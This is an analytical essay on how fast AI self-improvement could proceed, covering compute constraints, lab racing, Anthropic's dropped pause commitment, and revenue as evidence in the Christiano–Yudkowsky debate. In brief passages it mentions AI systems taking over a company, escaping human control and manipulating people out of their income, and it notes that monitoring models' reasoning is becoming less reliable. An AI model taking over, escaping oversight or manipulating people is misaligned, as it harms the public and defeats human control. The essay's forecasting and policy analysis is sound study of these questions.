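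Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Overall, the evidence favours an r above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a fizzle.

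Automation could also begin with a large jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AIs take no more computing power to run than today's models. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump, and the formula isn't believable for one this large. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with λ at 1.40 would make progress about 400,000 times as fast. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is weak evidence for what happens when effort rises ten-thousandfold.

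AI also affects takeoff before it can do all of the research. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson simulated takeoff, which he measures from 20% automation to full automation. He guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the software) as 20% automation. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff took about 12 years when people did all the research, and about five when AI automated part of the research and the wider economy. When he varied all the assumptions, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

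### Experiments need chips

Davidson considered the computing power needed for experiments the strongest objection to rapid software progress, though not a decisive one. Researchers test ideas by training models, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it uses at least 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. Chips that could complete the largest run in three months could then complete at most 100 useful experiments in that time, however many AI researchers there are. More efficient software doesn't raise this limit, because it makes the experiments and the largest run more powerful by the same factor, so a useful experiment still needs at least 1% of the largest run's computing power.

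According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in this way. They don't know whether experiments do have to grow. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and they might get better at it with more work. Davidson added that experimenters waste computing power on runs that have hidden bugs or continue after the answer is clear. AIs with plenty of time could plan each experiment more carefully, stop it sooner and spend weeks analysing the results. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computing power. Davidson's research suggested that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model often raises performance in a particular area of work by more than using five times as much training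 compute would.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes some evidence about how scarce computing power is inside a laboratory. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments on its newest models, the Astra class, because they might have dangerous hacking skills. The computing power used for these models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips already limit how much they can try. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

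Training time is a separate constraint. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and a new idea for training can't improve the AIs doing the research until someone has trained a model with it. Davidson argued that fast progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. If AIs have found improvements worth a factor of 10,000, training for one month instead of three loses a factor of three but still leaves a gain of more than 3,000-fold.

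Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and thinks it probably has a minimum. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software that feeds it instructions. But these affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips can take decades. If the generation time stops falling and each trip improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a faster exponential and later levels off. Takeoff could still be very fast, but doubling times wouldn't shrink without limit.

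### How a lead grows

Even if every company follows the same smooth path, accelerating progress increases the advantage of a small lead. Suppose the leader's software doubles after 6 months, then again after another 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, and a rival follows the same path 3 months later.

| Month | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's software compared with rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
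| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as good |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 10.5 | 3 | about 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 11.25 | 4 | about 1.75 | 4.8 times |

The rival never falls more than three months behind, but the amount of progress made in three months keeps growing. By the end, the leader can run nearly five times as many AI researchers as the rival on the same number of chips.

Halving the doubling time at every step is an extreme assumption. It matches an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs designing the computers they run on. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. This assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, doubling times shrink more slowly, but a three-month lead still goes from being worth a factor of about 1.6 at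 today's pace to about 14 after the ninth doubling, 17 months later.

Crowding therefore gives less protection against a dominant leader than it would with human researchers, even if every laboratory's progress is perfectly gradual. But the calculation assumes that the rival repeats all the leader's work with the same number of chips. If the companies share ideas, as in Christiano's picture, the rival's delay shrinks. If the rival in the table were only one month behind, the leader would be 2.2 times ahead at month 11.25 instead of 4.8 times.

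More chips can also overcome a late start. If the rival still starts three months late but has twice as many chips, its doublings take half as long (3, 1.5 and 0.75 months), because improvements don't get harder to find in the table's example. It catches up at month 6 and then pulls ahead. A small laboratory with a clever idea might therefore lose to a company that starts later but has a bigger data centre, if the idea leaks or the bigger company finds something similar.

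A minimum generation time would stop the gap from growing. If doublings never took less than 0.75 months, the efficiency gap from a three-month lead would level off at four doublings, a factor of 16. It would level off much lower if experiments kept the pace close to today's. A 16-fold lead in efficiency could still be very valuable, but whether it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage would depend on what the extra AI researchers could achieve outside the laboratory.

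### How much faster is research now?

AI companies publish many figures on how much they use AI for research, but fewer on how much faster the research goes. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures, in which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

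At OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) worked fewer total hours than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI) describes how quickly this spending has grown. By November, when OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it had reached $2,400 a day for the median researcher.

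Spending measures the agents' effort, though, and their results are uneven. In October, they completed without help 46% of the research tasks expected to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the complex code that runs finished models, where they failed 75% of the time. In the September report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

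The effect on overall speed is smaller than one might expect from such percentages. If AI did 26% of research work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90%. In reality, AI also helps people with the work they still do, and researchers can try things they would never have had time for. But as AI does more, the tasks it can't do take up a growing share of research time.

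OpenAI says that AI is "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but doesn't expect the overall pace to rise as fast as its usage figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the record doesn't show how much AI contributed. Tests of AI ability don't show this either. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study which found that many AI-written software changes pass a standard automated test but wouldn't be good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

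So far, AI's role in research looks much more like Christiano's picture than the one he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares. AI has taken on a growing share of writing ordinary code, fixing bugs and monitoring experiments, while people still choose what to pursue. A human researcher can read the results, and so could a rival company that obtained them. But Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is largely digital, has clear measures of success and gives companies a strong competitive reason to automate it. Companies also use their best systems internally before releasing them. Early automation and internal use both make a private head start more likely than Christiano's picture suggests.

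Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains aren't yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though newer systems are probably getting close. To estimate r properly, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies aren't required to publish this.

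## Can racing make takeoff faster?

OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement partly to keep up with its rivals. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research. He adds that he doesn't mean researchers should collectively speed up the field by much, especially in the short term. So competition can push a laboratory to go faster than its own chief scientist thinks the field should. Competition also wastes effort, and several rivals can move more slowly than one large project would.

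### More money, split more ways

Racing usually raises total spending above what a monopolist would spend. But the rivals divide the chips and researchers between them, and they often do the same work twice.

Suppose a project's speed is proportional to the square root of its budget, and rivals share nothing. Two rivals that split a single merged project's budget equally would each move at √0.5, or 71%, of its speed. If rivalry triples total spending, each rival would have 1.5 times the merged project's budget and move at √1.5, or 122%, of its speed.

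| Total spending | Each of two rivals, sharing nothing | Two rivals sharing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the merged project | 71% | 100% |
| Twice as much | 100% | 141% |
| Three times as much | 122% | 173% |

Two equal rivals match the merged project's pace when total spending doubles, whatever the exponent, because each then has the merged project's whole budget. Ten equal rivals would need ten times the spending. The last column treats rivals that share everything as one project with the combined budget. Real companies fall between sharing nothing and sharing everything. Leaks shrink any one company's lead but can speed up the field, because other companies don't have to repeat the work. Leaks slow the field only if companies invest less because they expect rivals to copy their results.

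The square root may understate how much splitting slows progress. Pachocki writes that meaningful progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, and a company with half the chips needs twice as long for a training run of a given size. Tripling spending also doesn't triple computing power if chip factories can't keep up. In the short run, rivals may mostly bid up the price of chips.

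Even if racing speeds everything up by 22%, a takeoff that would have lasted five years still lasts about four. The timing of the extra spending probably matters more. A race that starts while AI is weak uses up increases in spending that would otherwise have come later, which by Christiano's reasoning leaves less room for a jump, but one that starts only when AI is about to automate research could multiply spending at the worst moment. Companies are already well into the first kind of race. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone raised more than $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026. A government that decided late to treat AI as an arms race could still start something like the second kind.

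### Less time for testing

Skipping safety tests speeds up AI development only slightly today but could speed it up much more later. Suppose a company takes ten months to develop a model and two to test it. Skipping the tests would let it produce models 1.2 times as fast. If AI-run research then cuts development to one month while testing still takes two, skipping the tests would make the company three times as fast. The temptation to skip them therefore grows as takeoff proceeds, even if companies are no more reckless than before.

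Pachocki expects a similar bottleneck. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to monitor them, and he says this is getting less reliable. He thinks confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit general progress in AI. A rival that went ahead without that confidence would avoid this limit.

Some tests already take longer than the time between new models. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models pose biological risks, but says more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Rapid progress would cause this problem even without a race, though a race makes it harder to wait for the results.

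Competition also gives companies some reason to do safety work, because it can make a product better. Pachocki gives the example of training on human feedback, which was key to the early AI assistants. A company that had skipped it to save time would have had a worse product. This incentive applies to safety work that customers notice, but hardly to a search for rare and catastrophic behaviour.

### Keep the best system or sell it?

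A company whose newest AI is good at research can sell access to it or reserve it for its own staff. Selling access brings in money for chips, but the company gives up the advantage of being the only one that can use the AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of how much a private system might help its developer. In March 2026, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The advantage over a rival would be smaller still, because the rival's researchers would have had their own good AI models. If those models made them three times as productive, a fourfold gain would put Anthropic's staff only a third ahead.

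Laboratories need money, which gives them a reason to sell access to their systems. A laboratory that keeps everything to itself has to persuade investors to fund ever larger data centres even though it has no customers. In practice, a company can use a system internally for a few months and then release it. It can also sell a model's answers without revealing how the model works.

But rivals can also learn from a model's output by training their own models on it, which is called distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki says it did this mainly to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

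### Kokotajlo's case for a lone winner

If companies can hoard enough, one of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019) argued for this possibility in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, against people who thought that only a sudden jump could give one project such a lead. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* improves the argument, then explains why he no longer accepts it.

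Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A technological lead of 30 years probably wasn't enough to take over the world for much of history, but it plausibly was during and after the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead a would-be conqueror needs shrinks in proportion to how much progress speeds up. If so, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so the question is whether the front-runner could keep one for a few years.

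Kokotajlo listed factors that shorten or lengthen an AI company's lead. Spies, hackers, leaks and departing employees shorten it. Hoarding innovations lengthens it because nobody else can use them, but shortens it if the company gives up so much income that it loses to rivals who sell theirs. A big company may also be able to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, and being known as the leader attracts staff and investors. More users may also supply more data, which improves the product. Kokotajlo initially judged that the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

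This raises the question of why nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. His answer was that imitators then had decades to catch up and could steal ideas from an entire economy. In a soft takeoff, they would have a few years at most, and the ideas might all be inside one corporation.

The mistake he found was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Publicly available discoveries act like the wind, helping the leading project and its followers equally and so shrinking the leader's lead in time.

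Suppose, for example, that each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that others lack, a lead of three years. If the pace rises tenfold, those 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's conjecture, the leader would then need a three-year lead, which at the new pace is 3,000 ideas, so it would have to find another 2,700 that nobody else gets. Assuming its rivals hoard nothing, how long that takes depends on how much of its progress is private.

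| Share of the leader's new ideas that it keeps private | Time needed at 10 times today's pace | Time needed at 100 times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |
| 90% | 3 years | 4 months |

Kokotajlo used the 10% figure to illustrate his mistake, and with that figure the original argument appears to fail if research is ten times as fast. He also thought that one corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In this example, he is right only if research becomes much more than ten times as fast.

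AI-run research could make each company's progress depend less on ideas shared with its rivals, since its AIs might find most of its new ideas in its own data centre. A reader of the review added that leaks and spying depend partly on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth.

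Kokotajlo and Christiano were closer on this than Kokotajlo had expected. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that uses advanced technology to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, not one that goes to war with the United States. He thought AIs would probably have taken over the company itself by then.

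When projects keep their discoveries secret, the field moves more slowly because each project has to rediscover what others already know. Secrecy also makes it more likely that a single project will win. A secretive race could therefore produce a slower takeoff than an open one and still leave power in fewer hands.

### Why rivals find it hard to stop

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with these remarks and ask why firms that would all like to slow down might not.

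In one model, two firms earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does. Each advance by the leading firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Roughly, a firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits is larger than the chance of disaster. If another month's work adds 3% to all later profits and carries a 1% risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

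In this model, every firm moves at the same fixed speed until it quits, so rivalry leads firms to develop the technology further but not faster. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, both eventually stop, though no earlier than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, it can be rational for both to continue until disaster comes. Neither stops if each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who never will.

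*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms choose their speed as well, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both kept to the pace of safety research, which carries no risk. Both are better off going slowly if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 10% a year, but each may still race if it expects the other to. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace is. Competitors who believe they share a danger can therefore hold back without government help.

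Private use of the best systems weakens that restraint. If new abilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Training is also hard to observe from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

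Rivalry also gives companies a defensive reason to continue. Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for protection against other AIs. But he also doubts that any laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that six days after Pachocki published his essay, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. However, a laboratory gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by adopting one alone.

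### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop alone if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company's models were about to reach a new level of ability and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that contains no such unconditional promise.

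The main reason Anthropic gave was rivalry. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

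Anthropic gave three other reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, so their results were weak grounds for asking the whole industry to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. On this last point, Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

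The argument from rivalry is strong when competitors are close. If the leader pauses for a year and the next company is three months behind, that company catches up after three months and carries on, so the pause delays the frontier by only three months. The delay is longer if the follower had been relying on the leader's ideas, since it now has nothing new to copy. Kaplan's claim that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" is therefore too strong, but a lone pause delays the frontier by much less than its length suggests.

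Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. One is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

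Critics thought the change would intensify the race. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

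The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, raised the matter again on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. The statement also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In its announcement, the Center named the dropped pause commitments, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The Center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, both signed the statement.

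Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, when a resigning researcher accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". "Quietly" is also a little unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change in a public post and explained it at length. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, because the company's defence is that it can't stop while others continue.

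Rivalry clearly changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it is much less certain that the new policy sped up AI progress. The company wrote in February that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others pressed ahead, had not yet arisen, so the old promise wasn't slowing development at the time. The change may have done more to damage trust, which can decide whether rivals stop in the model in *Racing to Ruin*. But a promise to stop if others stop is close to what that model implies companies should do, if they could check on one another.

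Anthropic then slowed down without a promise. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage of training) for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A delay of a month or two is small, and researchers can do other work in the meantime, but it shows that competition hadn't made every unilateral delay impossible. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei published an essay around the same time proposing principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

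### Would a pause only store up a jump?

Some people object that pauses could create an overhang. Suppose developers freeze the size of their training runs for two years while the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. When the freeze ends, they can quadruple the computing power they use in one step, instead of doubling it each year. If they have also been improving their algorithms on small models, the jump is even bigger. On this view, racing makes takeoff more gradual, because companies use each new resource as soon as they have it.

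In 2021, Christiano accepted a version of this argument as applied to AI-run research, yet by November 2026 he wanted developers to pause work on better algorithms. These positions are compatible, since someone can accept that a pause stores up progress and still think the extra time is worth it.

The simplest reply to the overhang argument is that such a jump only returns AI to the level it would have reached anyway. In the example, developers at the end of the freeze have the same computing power they would have had without it, and they have had two more years to work on safety. But the jump leaves them with no experience of the systems in between, and some safety problems may appear only in those systems.

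The overhang may also be smaller than the example suggests. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still want some to serve their customers. If the stock of chips doubled once during the freeze instead of twice, the jump would be twofold. A freeze that also covered chip production would make the overhang smaller still.

The danger of sudden progress comes from a general pause that ends all at once. If only one company pauses, its competitors keep advancing the frontier, so any sudden progress when it resumes mostly makes up the ground it lost.

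Developers could avoid that by agreeing to raise the limit in steps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't test this, because firms in its model have the same top speed after a pause as before it, so no overhang builds up while they wait. With an overhang, companies would be most tempted to cheat at the end of a pause, because one that used all its idle chips on the first day could gain years of progress on any rival that kept to the schedule.

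## Did AI become a large industry before takeoff, as gradualists predicted?

Competition between AI projects has brought a great deal of money into AI, as gradualists expected. If rivals improve AI step by step and each step is worth paying for, AI should become a very large business before it can transform the world. Sudden takeoff is compatible with either a large or a small industry beforehand. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how large the industry might get, and some of their figures can be compared with company accounts from late 2026.

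### "Pretty darn prohibited"

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere (machinery built around the Sun to capture its energy), but not if things merely felt crazy. Yudkowsky took "crazy" to mean that many people were privately wondering whether he had been right. Christiano meant a surge in spending and investment. He expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chipmakers to expand so fast that they bid up the price of their inputs. He also expected speculation to raise the value of AI companies enough to finance investing a significant fraction of world output in AI research, hardware and data centres.

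Yudkowsky first replied that he expected bureaucracy to stop much of this from turning into GDP, though he supposed that so much spending could itself add hundreds of billions a year to world output. He asked whether the valuations would exceed those of Tesla and Bitcoin, each then worth a little under $1 trillion, since neither boom had led to much more housing or steel. Christiano didn't expect more steel either, because new manufacturing capacity would go into computers. He put current research spending at about $100 billion a year for hardware and $10 billion for AI, and said he was betting on "something more like trillions".

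In the transcript, Yudkowsky then asked whether people would spend this much in the hope of profit or because profits were already in the trillions. Christiano answered that they would do so mostly in hope, but that revenues were probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that "this all" sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

He was therefore rejecting the whole picture, including trillions of dollars in research spending and revenue. He didn't call any one part of it impossible, so it would be unfair to treat a $200 billion data centre budget as a refutation. He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could make huge profits in a way that regulators couldn't effectively prohibit. For example, a copy of GPT-5 running outside OpenAI might talk hundreds of millions of susceptible people into giving away their income. Trillions of dollars in profits would then attract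 matching investment, though this wasn't what he mainly expected. Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just from existing technology companies redirecting their research spending.

Asked later that night about a world ten years on in which AI was a pretty big deal but there was still no AGI, Yudkowsky conceded that he would be only mildly surprised. Such a world might have self-driving cars, a far better version of Codex (OpenAI's programming model) and AI companions powered by GPT-6, which he imagined as a "hundred-billion-dollar industry". He also said his model didn't rule out AI raising world growth to 10% in a year, but that this would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano thought 10% growth was very likely before any disaster but might come too late to be useful as evidence.

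Yudkowsky went further in his closing note, writing that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and the AI that ends the world could still be an odd prototype off to one side. He compared this with the first atomic bomb, which was a small part of all military research. Christiano had agreed that his own view required the dangerous system to be a fairly plain example of a technology that was already earning trillions. So spending alone can't settle the argument, because it also matters whether the AI that sets off takeoff comes from the part of the industry where the money went. Yudkowsky acknowledged the next day that it might.

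### The industry in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About half of it came in the third quarter. The growth started from a low base of $1.16 billion in revenue for the first half of 2025, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026).

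AI companies more often publish a "run rate", which projects recent sales over a whole year, usually by multiplying the latest month by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May (Willison, 2026). It was about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

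OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't strictly comparable. In October, AI shares fell on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley 2026). Axios reported that the earlier figure had been about $20 billion higher, and sources later said that it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does. OpenAI also projects a year of customers' usage from recent data (Landymore 2026). Together, the two companies had annualized revenue of $130 billion to $150 billion, depending on the method. This excludes Google and everyone else who sells AI.

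The companies that supply the equipment earn more. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double those of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. About 93% came from data centres. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

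| What Christiano foresaw in 2021 | Late 2026 | Has it happened? | Could a believer in fast takeoff accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research | Alphabet's whole capital budget is up to $205 billion | In size, but mostly for other purposes | Yes |
| Chip production surges | Nvidia's sales doubled in a year | Yes | Yes |
| Speculation drives up the value of AI companies | Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion | Yes | Yes |
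| AI and hardware research spending reaches trillions a year | Four companies' capital spending is about $0.74 trillion | No | Yes, if takeoff starts elsewhere |
| AI revenue reaches trillions a year | $0.13–0.15 trillion for the two leading laboratories | No | With difficulty |
| World output grows 10% in a year | About 3% | No | Yes, but it would favour Christiano |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the valuation. The valuation was about 18 times the company's run rate, so investors were paying mostly for growth that hadn't happened yet. By early December the shares were trading 45% higher.

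Most of the capital budgets go to buildings, chips and power, which serve customers as well as researchers. Christiano included new computing clusters in what the boom would finance, and if all such spending counts, his forecast is close to coming true. Nobody outside the companies can say how close it is if only money spent on getting AI to do AI research counts.

Christiano's forecasts for particular products did worse. He guessed that Codex would quickly reach some level of revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even from $10 million, five doublings would give only $320 million. If only a tenth of Anthropic's run rate came from programming, its programming revenue would be about $8 billion a year, 25 times as much. Yudkowsky had said he might bet against this forecast, with "literally anything else" counting as a win for him. He also said that if he had to bet on a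 sudden jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, like Codex. They never agreed on how to tell a jump from a smooth exponential, so neither won a bet, but Yudkowsky seems to have picked the right kind of product.

Christiano also predicted that Nvidia would lose its markup, which he put at about ten times cost, as competitors such as Google caught up. Five years later, Nvidia's quarterly net profit was $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion, a margin of 56%. He named no firm date, and the markup may yet shrink. But hundreds of billions of dollars in demand didn't quickly attract enough competition to erase one company's advantage, and gradualists rely on competition to do that.

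### A test using revenue

In 2023, Christiano proposed using AI revenue as early evidence of whether takeoff will be slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, he expected general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. In a fast takeoff they would earn less beforehand, but he didn't know how much less. He assumed the figure could be anywhere from $10 million, roughly what he would expect of "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just short of his own view. He treated each tenfold step within that range as equally likely.

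The range contains six tenfold steps. Two of them lie below $1 billion. Someone who held this version of the fast view would therefore have given a one-third chance to takeoff starting before revenue reached $1 billion, and a two-thirds chance to what actually happened. A believer in slow takeoff would have been almost certain of it. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff therefore favours the slow view by a factor of 1 ÷ 2/3, or 3/2. By $100 billion, four of the six steps have gone and the factor is 3. In general, if R is yearly revenue in dollars, the factor is

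6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

because log₁₀ of $10 trillion is 13. Christiano later allowed that the ceiling could be $100 trillion, close to the size of the whole world economy. There are then seven steps, and the factor becomes 7 / (14 − log₁₀ R).

| AI revenue a year | Factor with a $10 trillion ceiling | Factor with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.75 |
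| $100 billion | 3 | 2.33 |
| $130 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and might reach $10 billion within two or three years. It is now well above $10 billion. By his test, this multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by about 3.2. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 76% confident in a slow takeoff, while someone who began 90% confident in a fast one should still be about 74% confident in it. The choice of accounting hardly matters, since using revenue of $150 billion instead of $130 billion raises the factor only from 3.2 to 3.3. Anyone who already counted the first $1 billion as evidence has to divide the factor by 1.5, which leaves about 2.

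A commenter who agreed with much of this thought Christiano was overstating its importance, because Yudkowsky could update by a factor of four and still consider fast takeoff the most likely outcome. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get for one realistic view of a messy subject over another. Ten such updates would take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring one every few years.

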